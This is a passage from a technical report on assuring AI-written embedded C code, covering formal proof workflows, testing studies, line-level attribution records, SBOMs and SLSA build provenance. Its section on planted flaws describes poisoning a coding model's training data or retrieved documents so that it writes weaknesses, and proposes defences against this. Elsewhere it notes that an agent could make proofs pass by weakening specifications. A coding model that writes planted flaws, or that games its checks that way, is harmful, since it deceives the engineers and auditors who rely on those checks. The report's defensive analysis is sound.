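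Static analysis is good at finding memory errors and undefined behavior, and it does not depend on anyone's reading of the requirement. Sriram, Pradhan and Saha (2026), in *Tool-Guided Retrieval-Augmented Repair for Securing LLM-Generated C Code*, gave CodeLlama 7B feedback from the compiler, static analysis and symbolic execution (which explores many paths through a program at once). The share of its C programs with security defects fell from 49% to 19%. That model is small and old, so the size of the improvement may not carry over to newer, larger ones. Static analysis can also miss code that gets the requirement wrong. It would pass the rate limiter, for example, because 0.5 is as valid a number as 0.25.

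### Formal proof

Unlike a test, a formal proof covers every input, but only against a written specification. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a workflow called FORGE in which a model writes the code and proof tools check it, and the developer never has to read any formal notation. It uses Java and Claude Opus 4.8, and works like this:

1. A developer prepares a numbered list of requirements. The model writes the code in stages, from the overall structure down to the details, using a restricted subset of Java, and records which requirement each part implements.
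2. Ordinary tools compile the code, check that it stays within the subset, and look for requirements without code and code without requirements.
3. A translator extracts a model of the Java and turns it into a state machine, which lists the controller's modes and the events that move it from one to another. It then generates input for three provers.
4. Dafny checks each transition against a contract, which states what must be true before and after it. FDR4 searches the whole state machine for situations where it gets stuck or loops forever. Isabelle proves that certain conditions hold in every state and that every state has a way to continue.
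5. An audit rejects empty proofs. The team's original templates had generated conditions that were simply "true", which any prover accepts.
6. A program turns each failure into a correction prompt that identifies the Java code responsible, and the model tries again.

The team ran FORGE five times on each of three controllers from published studies: a small ground robot, a safety system for an underwater vehicle, and a robot that searches for chemical leaks. The generated programs had between 221 and 618 lines. All 15 runs passed every proof after two or three rounds, while none of 30 single attempts did. In another 15 runs, the model received compiler and translation errors but no results from the provers, and every final program failed at least one prover. Eight of those programs failed only one of the three provers and would have passed without it.

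All ten attempts at the ground robot used a name that clashes with a reserved word, and all ten at the chemical detector failed to compile. These errors are obstacles to proof, so the zero out of 30 does not show that the 30 controllers would have been dangerous. The 15 successes also have limits. FORGE generates Dafny's contracts from the Java code, so a wrong number in the code can end up in the contract. The requirement check finds missing code but not incorrect code. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that the extracted model has the same meaning as the Java code. Whether a certification authority would give credit for such proofs is a separate question.

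Suppose the supplier proves that the rate limiter never moves the actuator by more than 0.5 degrees per call. The proof covers every position and every command, including the first cycle after power-up, which a tester might forget. It does not cover how often the scheduler calls the function, and it usually does not cover the compiler or the hardware. If the author of the specification also took "cycle" to mean "call", the proof is valid and the actuator still moves at 50 degrees per second.

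Proof makes that mistake easier to find, because a reviewer can concentrate on one line of specification instead of 40 lines of C. This advantage lasts only while the specification stays fixed. Embedded Computing Design's *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* describes an agent that repaired proofs in about an hour in SPARK, a language with specifications built into the code. The agent could work that fast because the code already specified what was correct and why, and the prover showed exactly which parts no longer held. An agent allowed to edit the specifications as well as the code could also make the proof succeed by weakening the specifications, so someone has to compare them before and after each run.

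### Flaws planted on purpose

Flaws in model-written code can come from attackers as well as from accidents such as misread requirements. Someone who gets examples into a model's training data may be able to make it write a particular flaw in particular circumstances while its other code looks normal. An attacker can also induce a model to write code with weaknesses by getting a coding tool to retrieve a crafted document while it works. *Mitigating Risks to Dependability from Vibe-Coding C for Embedded Systems*, a University of Waterloo thesis, examines this second route and proposes "canary functions" as a defense. The team regenerates and retests a chosen set of functions whenever it adds documents that the tool can retrieve, and treats any new weakness in them as a warning.

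Passing tests is weaker evidence than usual when an agent may have read poisoned documents, since an attacker can design a flaw that likely tests would miss. Tracing each line back to a requirement helps, because a planted behavior normally has no requirement behind it. Teams should also put the documents that an agent can read under the same change control as the code. For each function, they should record the model version and the documents the agent used, so that they can find the affected code if poisoning is discovered.

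### Whether origin matters once code passes

One side of this dispute holds that checks apply to the code, not its author. *Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code* (2026) describes a set of tools that combines proof with a MISRA check and works on any C code, whoever or whatever wrote it. In a small trial, the tools rejected the model-written versions of one module because they broke required MISRA rules. The reference version had the same problem once the checker included its header files. AdaCore's *AI Code Generation for Safety-Critical Software* goes further. Under the headline "No One Should Trust AI to Write Their Code", it offers a product that "proves every line". AdaCore sells that product, but the argument does not depend on it. If the proof is complete and the specification is right, knowing who wrote the code adds no assurance.

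The other side replies that real projects rarely have complete proofs. They have tests and reviews, which sample the code's behavior and were shaped by decades of experience with human mistakes. Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) tried to measure whether such checks suit model-written code in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*. They generated 233,300 Python programs with the five small or older models from Konstantinou's study and found 73,785 faulty ones, 59% of which were easy to expose. From the rest, they kept the fault that was hardest to expose for each task and model, 6,066 in all, and had a model write tests for them.

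They then picked subsets of those tests that reached the same coverage as the whole collection. A test triggers a fault if the faulty program gives a different result from the correct one. Subsets that maximized statement coverage, the criterion DO-178C uses at Level C, triggered 32.9% of the hard faults. Subsets that maximized branch coverage, which is close to the Level B criterion, triggered 38.9%. But only 1% to 2% of the faults made a test fail, because the expected results in the tests were usually wrong too. The researchers also tried mutation testing, in which a tool makes small artificial changes to a program to check whether the tests catch them. Tests that were good at catching these changes triggered only 32.2% of the models' faults. Earlier research had found that such changes closely resemble human mistakes, and Hamidi and colleagues conclude that models make a different kind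 of mistake.

The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. It had no human-written faults for comparison, and it kept only the hardest faults, which are difficult for any test suite to detect. The tests came from a model that had access to the faulty code, whereas DO-178C requires tests based on the requirements. The 1% to 2% is therefore mostly evidence of correlated error and only weak evidence of how avionics testing would perform.

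The dispute comes down to how well the checks catch human and model faults. Suppose 10% of functions start out faulty, whoever writes them, and a test suite catches 90% of human faults but only 60% of model faults. Among the functions that pass, 0.01 / 0.91 = 1.1% of the human-written ones are still faulty, compared with 0.04 / 0.94 = 4.3% of the model-written ones, or about four times as many. If the suite catches both kinds equally well, the difference disappears. The 90% and 60% are invented, and none of these studies measured the real rates.

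Thomas and Wagner (2026) warn in *Culture Clashes* of both over-reliance on models in safety engineering and unwarranted rejection of them. Generated C full of careful-looking checks could lead reviewers to trust it too much, and a label identifying code as model-written could lead them to reject it without good reason.

The experiments most clearly support a narrower claim, that it matters whether the tests are independent of the code. Hiding the code from the model that wrote the tests raised detection from 14% to 25%, across all five models and without a change of tool. Besides recording which code a model wrote, a team also needs to know who or what wrote the tests and the specification, and whether that author had seen the code. No one has yet measured whether requirements-based tests miss a model's faults in C more often than an engineer's. Measuring this would take one test suite and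 a set of real faults of each kind.

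## Recording who or what wrote each line

In the invented example, the supplier had an accurate record of where the rate limiter came from until the squash merge. To keep such a record for years, a team can use commit trailers, line-level records, saved session logs or signed records. Each contains information the others lack, so it makes sense to combine them.

### What each kind of record captures

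A commit trailer takes almost no effort to add. Developers also use the most common one, `Co-Authored-By`, to credit human co-authors. The Linux kernel project tried an alternative, `Assisted-by`, which credits the model as a tool. Attested Delivery's *ADR 0005* (2026), a design document for a software delivery pipeline, rejects the co-author form because it makes a claim about authorship, whereas using a tool is a fact about the process. Either trailer applies to the whole commit, so the rate limiter's commit would have the same trailer if the agent had written only one of its 40 lines.

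A line-level record lists ranges of lines in each file and who or what wrote each range. These records take up little storage. If a model had written the supplier's entire 200,000-line system in blocks of 20 lines, the record would have 10,000 entries of about 300 bytes each, or 3 MB in total. The tooling takes more work, because every editor and agent has to write the records and something has to update them whenever the code's history changes.

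A session log preserves the whole exchange between engineer and model, including the prompts, the commands the agent ran and the drafts it replaced. Leith (2026), in *Between the Commits*, published the logs of a 21,000-line Python tool that Claude models wrote in 25 sessions and 210 commits. In 14.3% of code-generation events, the agent's code contained an error that the tests caught before the commit. Git does not record those errors, but a supplier would need a record of them to learn what mistakes a model tends to make. The figure comes from one project, and it omits any mistake that the code and tests shared, since the model wrote both.

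Session logs are less reliable as evidence that code is correct. Leith found at least one factual error in between a fifth and a quarter of the agent's replies. The agent's statements were 94.3% accurate when it reported or verified a fact and 79.4% accurate when it proposed a design fix. Its explanation can help an investigator reconstruct how a function was written, but someone still has to check that the function is correct.

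A signed record includes a cryptographic signature, which lets anyone check who issued the record and whether it has changed since. If an engineer pastes in a chatbot's function and declares it hand-written, the signature proves only that the engineer made that declaration.

| Record | What it captures | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit trailer | That a tool took part, and sometimes which model | One line per commit | Which lines, and how much |
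| Line-level record | Lines, model and a link to the session | Tooling in every editor | Pasted code, unless someone declares it |
| Session log | Prompts, discarded drafts, failed tests | Confidential storage, time to search | A direct link to the final lines |
| Signed record | Who declared what, and any approvals | Managing keys and approvals | Whether the declaration is true |

### Agent Trace, field by field

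Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has proposed *Agent Trace* (2026) as a standard for line-level records. Version 0.1.0 came out in January 2026 as a request for comments, and the specification's website still showed that version on November 22.

The specification is meant to produce records that any compliant tool can read and write, that cover whole files or single lines, that vendors can extend with their own data, and that are readable without special software. It does not cover legal ownership, the model's training data or the quality of the code, and it does not require a particular user interface. Its records therefore have no standard place for a review or a test result.

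Each record is a JSON object, a text format made of named fields:

| Field | Mandatory | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| `version` | Yes | Version of the specification |
| `id` | Yes | Unique identifier of the record |
| `timestamp` | Yes | When the tool made the record |
| `vcs` | No | Version-control system and revision; for Git, the 40-character commit hash |
| `tool` | No | Name and version of the tool |
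| `files` | Yes | Path of each file and the conversations that contributed to it |
| `conversations` | Yes, in each file | Line ranges, with an optional link to the conversation, a contributor and related links, such as one to the prompt |
| `contributor` | No | `human`, `ai`, `mixed` or `unknown`, and optionally the model's identifier |
| `ranges` | Yes, in each conversation | First and last line, with an optional hash of the content and a contributor that overrides the conversation's |
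| `metadata` | No | Anything else, such as a confidence score |

Some of these choices cause problems. Line numbers refer to the file at the recorded revision, but the `vcs` field that holds the revision is optional, and the specification's minimal example omits it. Without a revision, nobody can tell which version of the file the line numbers describe. The schema (the formal definition that software uses to check records) accepts only two-part version numbers such as 1.0, so the specification's sample records, which use 0.1.0, fail the check.

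A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from text. The `content_hash` field lets a tool recognize a block of code that has moved. The sample records use MurmurHash, which is fast but easy to forge, so the field cannot prove that nobody tampered with the code.

Git computes a commit's hash from the commit's contents, so a record that includes the hash cannot be part of the same commit. The record has to go in a database, a later commit or a Git note, which is a comment that Git attaches to a commit without changing it. Cursor leaves where to store the record and how to handle merges and rebases up to each tool. A rebase replays commits from a new starting point and gives them new hashes.

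### Git AI and the signed workflow

Git AI is an open-source extension to Git that stores line-level records in Git notes. As a working tool, it needs rules for details that Agent Trace leaves open, such as where the records go and what happens to them in a rebase. Thoughtworks (2026), a software consultancy, lists Git AI as an implementation of Agent Trace and reports support from the coding agents Cline and OpenCode, but Attested Delivery counts Git AI and Agent Trace among at least four incompatible formats. Both could be right if Git AI has its own internal format and can export to Agent Trace, but a supplier should test that export before depending on it.

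In July 2026, the TODO Group, a network for companies' open-source offices, described a signed workflow using OpenFab, an experimental open-source project, as its example. OpenFab turns a plain-language request into a specification with machine-checkable acceptance criteria, then generates the code and runs the checks. If they pass, it signs a record of how it produced the code. The group calls this record an AI bill of materials. A set number of people must also approve the change, so the agent cannot merge its own work. The signed record is kept with the repository, and anyone can verify it offline.

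OpenFab records the steps that produced a piece of software, while Agent Trace records the origin of individual lines, and a supplier could use both. Of the features in either, named approvals come closest to the independence that DO-178C requires. But OpenFab generates the acceptance criteria as well as the code, so the same misreading of a requirement could end up in both. The signed record would then show that every check had passed, and the approvers would have to catch the mistake.

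### The rate limiter's record

Suppose the agent's draft takes up lines 101 to 140 of a file called `actuator_rate.c`. An Agent Trace record for that commit could look like this, with invented values throughout:

```json
{
  "version": "0.1",
  "id": "7d3b1c52-8e4f-4a6b-9c21-5f0e8d7a3b94",
  "timestamp": "2026-02-10T09:42:00Z",
  "vcs": {
    "type": "git",
    "revision": "3f9c2e7a51b04d8896aec1f2740bd35e9a6c8f10"
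  },
  "tool": { "name": "claude-code", "version": "2.1.0" },
  "files": [{
    "path": "src/actuator_rate.c",
    "conversations": [{
      "url": "urn:uuid:c0a4e6d2-13b7-4f58-8a90-2e6b7d1f4c35",
      "contributor": {
        "type": "ai",
        "model_id": "anthropic/claude-opus-4-5-20251101"
      },
      "ranges": [{
        "start_line": 101,
        "end_line": 140,
        "content_hash": "murmur3:5c1d07ae"
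      }]
    }]
  }],
  "metadata": { "requirement": "LLR-212" }
}
```

The version is "0.1" so that the record passes the schema. The `url` field contains an identifier in the supplier's own archive. The specification's samples link instead to the vendor's server, which may not exist in 20 years. The requirement number is an addition because Agent Trace has no field for it.

The engineer then rewrites lines 111 to 120, which handle the first cycle after power-up, and commits the change. Under the specification, readers find out who wrote a line by running `git blame`, which shows the last commit to change it, and then looking for the line in that commit's record. For line 130, they find the agent's commit, whose record lists the contributor as `ai`. For line 115, they find the engineer's commit, which has no record if no agent took part. Without a record, a reader cannot tell whether a person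 wrote the line or the tool failed, so the team should write a record for human work too, with `human` as the contributor. The schema requires that entry to be inside a "conversation", even though there was none.

This procedure can fail if lines have moved since the agent's commit. If someone later adds 25 lines at the top of the file, line 130 becomes line 155. Blame still finds the agent's commit, but a search for line 155 in that commit's record finds nothing, because the range ends at 140. The lookup needs the line's number in the original commit, which `git blame -n` prints.

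Next, a colleague runs a formatter that replaces every tab in the file with spaces. This changes all 40 lines, so blame attributes them all to the formatting commit. Leith notes that the standard method for tracing a bug to its source has the same weakness and can mistake a reformatting commit for the origin. The content hash no longer matches either, unless the tool ignores spacing when computing the hash. If an agent had done the formatting and signed the commit, the engineer's 10 lines would appear to be model-written.

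The squash merge then replaces all three commits with a new one. The earlier records still exist, but they refer to commits that are not on the main branch.

| After | True origin | Blame and trailers | Blame and Agent Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's draft | 40 model | 40 model | 40 model |
| Engineer's rewrite | 30 model, 10 human | 30 model, 10 human | 30 model, 10 human if the rewrite has a record |
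| Reformatting | 30 model, 10 human | 40 human | 40 with no record |
| Squash merge | 30 model, 10 human | 40 model if the trailer survives, otherwise 40 human | 40 with no record |

Reformatting is the easier problem to fix. `git blame -w` ignores changes in spacing, and Git can also skip commits that the team lists. The list works better when a formatter splits long lines, although Git may then match a new line to the wrong old one. Both options work only if the team commits formatting changes separately.

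To preserve attribution through a squash, a script has to run before anyone deletes the branch. It runs blame on the branch and writes a new record for the squash commit, marking the agent's 30 lines (101–110 and 121–140) as `ai` and the engineer's 10 lines (111–120) as `human`. If the main branch has changed the same file, the script must match the lines by content. Turning off squash merging in repositories that contain safety-critical code is simpler, but it makes the history longer.

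### Settings, pasted code and mixed lines

All of this assumes that the tool makes a record. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that users of Claude Code can replace its commit attribution with any text, and that both users and administrators can turn off Cursor's trailer. The default for adding Copilot as a co-author in Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, changed in three consecutive releases. According to Attested Delivery, the editor was adding the line silently, and its developers reversed this after complaints in April and May 2026. If an auditor finds that Copilot trailers appeared in a repository that spring and then vanished, the cause may be a changed default rather than a change in how the engineers worked.

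A supplier can treat these settings like compiler options by putting the tool's version and configuration under change control and making a trial commit after every upgrade to check whether the attribution still appears.

Code pasted from a chatbot needs a declaration from the engineer, because no agent is running to record it. Attested Delivery adopted the git-creep format, which has 18 trailer fields, including one for how the code was produced. It gives a confidence weight of 1.00 to tool-recorded work, 0.50 to chatbot code that the developer declared and 0.25 to chatbot code that was only detected by software. The weights are meant for productivity statistics and are not based on measured error rates. The useful part for an audit is the distinction between the three kinds of evidence, and the record should state which one applies.

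Agents can also write code indirectly, for example with a script that generates a table of constants. Cursor recommends attributing the result to the agent and suggests taking a snapshot of the files before and after the script runs.

Mixed authorship is common. In one study that Horikawa and colleagues cite, 45.1% of merged pull requests from Claude Code went through further changes. Agent Trace has the type `mixed` for this, but it covers anything from a corrected comma to a near-complete rewrite. If an engineer corrects the rate limiter's limit from 0.5 to 0.25 on a line the agent wrote, blame attributes the whole line to the engineer, although the agent wrote everything except the number. An engineer may also dictate an algorithm so precisely that the model does little more than type it. A cautious rule is to treat a mixed line as model-written wherever the label affects how closely someone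 checks the code. This requires some extra checking, but the opposite error could let model-written code through with too little.

### Rejecting changes without a record

Git can run a small program, called a hook, before it completes a commit. Attested Delivery uses one that never blocks a commit, even if the hook fails, to avoid annoying developers. Commits from computers without the hook have no AI trailers, a risk noted in the design document. Engineers can also skip such hooks with a command-line option.

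For safety-critical code, the check belongs on the server, which every change has to pass through, and it should reject a change that fails. It could test the following:

1. Every commit that touches the safety-critical directories has a record, and the record's revision matches the commit.
2. The ranges cover every line that the commit added or changed.
3. Each range labeled `ai` or `mixed` gives the model's full identifier and points to a session log that exists in the supplier's archive.
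4. A range labeled `unknown` has the approval of a named engineer.

Running the check when the engineer pushes the commits also avoids the problem with hashes, because by then the commits exist and the records can refer to them.

The check cannot detect when an engineer pastes in a model-written function and labels it `human`. Black Duck's finding that developers use assistants despite bans suggests that engineers will make false declarations wherever honest ones are penalized, so declaring model-written code should not carry a penalty. The policy of Deno, an open-source tool for running JavaScript, states, "There is no penalty for using AI tools".

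### What open-source projects require

Voluntary disclosure has been hard to sustain in the Linux kernel, which also runs in many embedded devices. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reports that kernel developer Sasha Levin pushed for written rules at the 2025 Maintainers Summit and that they shipped with Linux 7.0. The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* called for a trailer with the agent's name and the model's version. The project's patch checker at first reported an error because it expected an email address there, so Levin (2026) had to write a patch to make it accept the tag.

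In July 2026 developers proposed shortening the tag to `Assisted-by: LLM`, and the rules soon changed to match. The proposal, which Corbet (2026) circulated, argued that naming models gave their makers free advertising and added little useful information. Theodore Ts'o, in an email that Chehab (2026) quoted, added that some developers use unreleased models whose names may not be public. Corbet also noted that at least one maintainer was deleting the tags before applying patches. In reply, Konstantin Ryabitsev showed a version that lists what the model did, such as `Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]`. A safety team would find that useful, because it shows when an LLM wrote both the code and its tests, which may then share a mistake.

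By October Levin was proposing to remove the tag. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that only about 10% of the 18,533 commits in Linux 7.3 up to its seventh release candidate had it, although developers are believed to use AI far more widely. Many contributors did not know about the rule, and others ignored it. By November 5 the Linux kernel documentation no longer had a section on attribution. The rules still forbid agents to add `Signed-off-by`, the line in which a contributor certifies the right to submit the code, and the person who submits a patch is fully responsible for it.

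Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, opposed rules against AI tools in the same discussion. He argued that developers need to understand their code whatever tools they use, and suggested sarcastically that the project might as well ban compilers. The comparison is a reason to keep records in avionics, where DO-178C applicants may use any compiler they can justify but must record which one they used.

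According to an LWN.net report quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), maintainers still want to know how contributors made a patch, but will ask for this in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches. Cover letters are not part of the Git history. LPAR, a blog critical of the change, objects that when defects turn up, nobody will readily know whether a model introduced them. A device maker that ships Linux should treat the kernel's `Assisted-by` tags as a partial sample from 2026 and infer nothing from a missing tag.

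According to a participant in the kernel's mailing-list discussion, Kubernetes, a system for running software across many servers, requires contributors to disclose AI use but forbids trailers that credit an AI tool. Another participant defended the kernel's tag because people can search for it, which is much harder with "vague paragraphs".

For open source in general, *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) examined the 1,000 most-starred active repositories on GitHub and found that only 118 had a policy on AI contributions. Of these policies, 78% allow AI contributions and 22% discourage them, which contradicts the claim in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) that most projects have banned or heavily restricted them. Of the 118 policies, 74% require a person to oversee the contribution.

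Hora and Robbes count 60 policies, or 51%, as requiring disclosure. Their count includes the policy of Electron, a toolkit for desktop applications, which only encourages disclosure. Four policies say that disclosure is unnecessary, and the other 54 leave the question open. So at most 6% of these popular projects require contributors to disclose AI use, and a supplier should not expect its open-source components to come with a reliable account of their origin.

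The thresholds for disclosure are vague too. Several policies ask for disclosure only if AI help was "significant", "substantial" or "meaningful". The project picoclaw has three levels: fully AI-generated, mostly AI-generated with significant human changes, and mostly human-written. The rate limiter would probably fall in the middle level, if 10 rewritten lines out of 40 count as significant changes. A supplier can avoid this ambiguity by asking for line ranges.

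### What to keep, and for how long

For each model-written function, the record should contain the model's full identifier, the tool and its version, the prompt, the documents the agent read, and the reviewer. The kernel's shortened tag leaves out the model, so it would not help anyone find the code a faulty model wrote.

The reviewer's entry should state whether the reviewer was a person. Posch reports that kernel developers now run several models over each patch, so an entry marked only "reviewed" could refer to a person or a model. The record should also state whether whoever wrote the tests had seen the code.

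The prompt is worth keeping because it shows what the engineer asked for. If the rate limiter moves too fast, an investigator can see whether the prompt defined "cycle". The prompt and the model's name will not let anyone regenerate the function, because the same prompt can produce different code each time, as the TODO Group points out, and the vendor will probably have retired the model long before the aircraft leaves service.

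It makes sense to keep authorship records as long as the release's other configuration records, which should last at least until the last unit leaves service. For an airliner, that can be 30 years. The supplier should copy session logs into its own archive as plain text when the engineer commits the code, and exempt them from any scheduled deletion of chat logs. Over 30 years, signing keys can leak and signature methods can become breakable, so someone has to re-sign the archive from time to time while the old signatures are still trustworthy.

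Prompts can contain unpublished requirements, customers' data or details of a weapon, so they should not sit in a repository that many people can read or that goes to customers. The supplier can put a hash of the prompt in the shared record and keep the text itself in a restricted archive. An auditor with access can then confirm that the archived prompt is the original. The hash must be cryptographic, such as SHA-256, because a non-cryptographic hash such as MurmurHash is too easy to forge. The supplier should also add a random string to the prompt before hashing it, and store that string with the prompt. Without the string, an outsider who guesses the wording of a short prompt could compute the hash and confirm the guess.

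Signing services can also leak information. The signed records that Attested Delivery describes use short-lived certificates and an entry in Rekor, a signature log whose main instance is public. An entry can reveal that a repository was active on a particular day, which a defense supplier may not want to publish. Such a supplier can run a private log, as long as its auditors can access it.

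## Carrying the record through builds and software bills of materials

An attribution record refers to commits in the supplier's repository, but the aircraft manufacturer in the invented example may receive only a compiled program and an SBOM. To find out who or what wrote a function in that program, someone has to trace the file back to a commit. Suppliers can do much of this with the security records they already keep to detect tampering and find vulnerable components. Those records have no standard field for whether a model wrote the code, so the supplier has to add a link to the attribution record.

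### What an SBOM lists

CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) sets out the data an SBOM should contain. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote it with 17 partner agencies from several countries to replace a 2021 list. Of its 17 data fields, nine describe the SBOM itself, such as its date and version, and eight describe each component. For the supplier's own program, those eight could look like this, with invented values:

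| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Component Name | Flight control software |
| Component Producer | The supplier |
| Component Version | 4.2 |
| Component Identifiers | Supplier's part number; source commit `6c05…` |
| Component Hash Value | `91f3…` |
| Component Hash Algorithm | SHA-256 |
| Component License | Proprietary |
| Component Dependency Relationship | Includes the motor driver library and the operating system |

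The rate limiter does not appear, and a correct SBOM would normally leave it out. CISA counts a supplier's own code as a separate component if it is an independent unit that the supplier can track, such as a library with its own version number. A 40-line function inside a larger program does not meet that definition.

Some of the other fields are less useful for attribution than their names suggest. SBOM Author is the organization that generated the SBOM. SBOM Tool Name is the program it used, so an AI product's name there would mean only that the product was used to generate the SBOM. Component Producer allows one organization per component, which here is the supplier, whatever tools its engineers used.

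CISA recommends that developers who copy code from another project list it as a dependency, as if they had made a local copy of the whole project, so that a later vulnerability notice for that project also alerts people to the copied code. This recommendation could apply to model output only if someone knew which project the model had reproduced, and often there is no such project.

### Fields that could carry origin

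Suppliers mostly write SBOMs in one of two formats. SPDX is a Linux Foundation project that began with license tracking. CycloneDX began in 2017 at OWASP, a software security community. Version 1.7 came out in October 2025, and Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025) made it a formal standard two months later. The project has announced version 2.0.

Both formats can hold more than CISA's minimum, and several of their fields could record that a model wrote some code:

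| Field | Intended use | Problem for attribution |
|---|---|---|
| SPDX snippet | License and copyright of a range within a file | No field for a tool or model |
| SPDX annotation | Dated comment by a person, organization or tool | Free text |
| CycloneDX pedigree | How a modified component differs from its original | New code has no original |
| CycloneDX annotation | Comment on any item, with an optional signature | Free text |
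| CycloneDX formulation | How a component was made, as workflows, tasks and steps | Covers a component, not lines |
| CycloneDX citation | Who supplied a piece of data in the SBOM | Describes the SBOM, not the code |

An SPDX snippet comes closest to a line-level record, because it can point to specific lines, such as lines 101 to 140 of `actuator_rate.c`. In SPDX 2.3, a snippet must give a range of bytes and can also give a range of lines. A supplier could attach an annotation with the model's name to each snippet. SPDX 3 reorganized the format, so the supplier should check these fields against the version its tools write.

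The CycloneDX specification defines pedigree broadly, as data about the lineage of software or the process that created or altered it. But CycloneDX's *Pedigree* presents the pedigree field as a record for components that someone has forked, repackaged or modified. Erlang Ecosystem Foundation's *SBoM.CycloneDX.V17.Pedigree*, which documents a tool that writes the format, lists the field's contents as ancestors, descendants, commits, patches and notes. If the supplier's agent had patched an open-source library, the pedigree could list the agent's commit, whose message could include the trailer. The rate limiter is new code with no ancestor, so a pedigree entry for it would stretch the field's purpose.

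Formulation fits better because it describes how something was made. A step could name the agent, the model and a hash of the prompt. To use it for the rate limiter, the supplier would have to list the source file as a component, which CycloneDX allows. If an average file has 400 lines, doing this for every file in the 200,000-line system would add 500 entries to an SBOM that had a few dozen. Each entry would still apply to the whole file unless someone described the line ranges in text.

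CycloneDX also distinguishes the author of a component from the tools that made the SBOM, but it defines an author as a person. A supplier that enters a model's name as an author misuses the field, and a program that reads the SBOM may treat the model as a contact.

The line-level attribution record is simpler to keep outside the SBOM, with only the record's address and hash included. CISA expects a new SBOM for every release, and customers will copy it into their own security tools, but the attribution record may reveal how the supplier works. Ecma International makes a similar case for storing formulation data in a separate document with its own access rules. Citations can then show whether a tool or an employee supplied the link.

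### Two meanings of "AI bill of materials"

An AI bill of materials (AI-BOM) usually lists the models and datasets in a product. CycloneDX calls its version an ML-BOM, and CISA and its G7 partners published minimum elements for such lists in May 2026. The TODO Group, however, uses "AI-BOM" for a record of how AI helped write the software.

A product's ML-BOM doesn't show whether a model wrote its code. The flight control system contains no machine learning, so its ML-BOM would be empty even if a model had written all 200,000 lines. A drone with a vision model and entirely hand-written code would list the vision model in its ML-BOM but have no model-written code to report. A purchasing contract that asks for "an AI-BOM" therefore has to specify whether it means a list of machine learning components or a record of model-written code. Otherwise, the supplier can comply by delivering an empty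 list.

### What a build platform signs

A supplier also needs evidence that a particular program came from a particular commit. SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts and pronounced "salsa", is an industry specification for producing it. SLSA recommends writing the evidence as in-toto attestations. An in-toto attestation has three layers:

- The predicate contains the facts, such as which platform ran the build.
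- The statement ties those facts to a subject, which it identifies by a hash of the file or commit.
- The envelope holds the signature.

A release build of the supplier's program would work like this:

1. The supplier asks the build platform to build the main branch. The platform fetches it and records the exact commit, `6c05…`.
2. The platform runs the compiler and the other build steps.
3. It computes the SHA-256 hash of the finished program, `91f3…`, which becomes the subject.
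4. It writes the predicate. This includes the type of build, the parameters the supplier set, the platform's identity and the inputs it fetched, including the commit.
5. It signs the result.

SLSA's *Build* track ranks the strength of evidence about how a program was built. Level 1 requires the supplier to have a record of the build, Level 2 requires a hosted platform to sign that record, and Level 3 requires the platform to be hardened against tampering during the build. At Level 3, one build cannot plant files in a cache that another build uses, and no build step can access the signing key.

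Even at Level 3, the list of inputs is complete only on a "best effort" basis, so it may omit a compiler that was already installed on the build machine. An avionics supplier would still need the development environment index that DO-178C requires.

### What the source requirements add

Version 1.2 of SLSA also sets requirements for the repository, in its *Source* track. Level 1 requires the code to be in a version-control system. Level 2 requires a permanent history and signed evidence of who made each change and when. At Level 3 the system must also enforce the organization's own rules, and at Level 4 two trusted people must agree to every change on a protected branch.

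The evidence these requirements produce identifies whoever was logged in, who may not have written the code. In the invented example, the agent commits under the engineer's identity and a colleague approves the change, so the repository could meet Level 4 with evidence that identifies both people but not the model.

Giving the agent its own account would make the record more accurate, but it could require an extra reviewer. SLSA defines a trusted person as a human, so an agent cannot be one of the two trusted people required for a change, and two people would have to review what it writes. An organization may exempt a "trusted robot" from such rules, but only if no single person can influence the robot's identity or code. An agent that writes whatever one engineer asks for is hard to fit into that definition. A team under time pressure therefore has a reason to keep the agent on the engineer's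 account.

Squash merging creates another gap. SLSA allows a repository to have no evidence about commits from unprotected branches, such as the temporary branch where the agent and the engineer worked. The squash commit on the main branch may therefore be the first one with signed evidence.

A supplier can close part of this gap with a rule of its own. SLSA lets an organization define properties with names that start with `ORG_SOURCE_`, and the repository adds them to its signed summary when it enforces the matching rule. The supplier could define `ORG_SOURCE_AI_RECORDED` to mean that the server rejects any commit without an attribution record. The property applies only from the commit where enforcement starts, and if someone turns the rule off for a week, that starting point moves to the commit where enforcement resumes. Earlier code has no such assurance, and for an avionics supplier that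 could be most of the system.

### Valid signatures on malicious packages

On May 11, 2026, attackers published 84 malicious files across 42 packages from TanStack, an open-source JavaScript project. All of them had valid signed provenance. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) describes how it happened:

1. An attacker opened a pull request. An automated workflow ran the attacker's code with the project's own permissions.
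2. That code planted files in a cache, and the project's release workflow later used them.
3. The planted code ran inside the release build, read an identity token from memory and used it to publish and sign the packages.

The signed records correctly named the repository, the workflow and the build platform. According to SLSA, the platform met only Level 2, and Level 3 isolation would have blocked the poisoned cache. The unsafe workflow that let the attacker in is outside SLSA's scope at every level. Both release runs failed, so an alert on packages published from failed runs could have caught the attack within minutes.

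A signed program can contain code that is in no commit. Attribution records cannot cover such code, so even a complete set of records for the repository may not cover the whole program. A second party can check for added code by building the same commit on separate machines and comparing the resulting files. This works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always produces the same bytes. Embedded projects that fix their compiler and settings have a good chance of achieving this once they remove timestamps from the output.

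Even an uncompromised Level 3 build proves little about authorship. Its signature shows that a known platform built the program from a known commit. The signature would be equally valid whether a model wrote the rate limiter, the engineer wrote it, or the engineer copied it from a competitor. SLSA also does not rate the quality of the source code or protect against a supplier that deliberately ships malicious software.

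### Putting authorship into a signed statement

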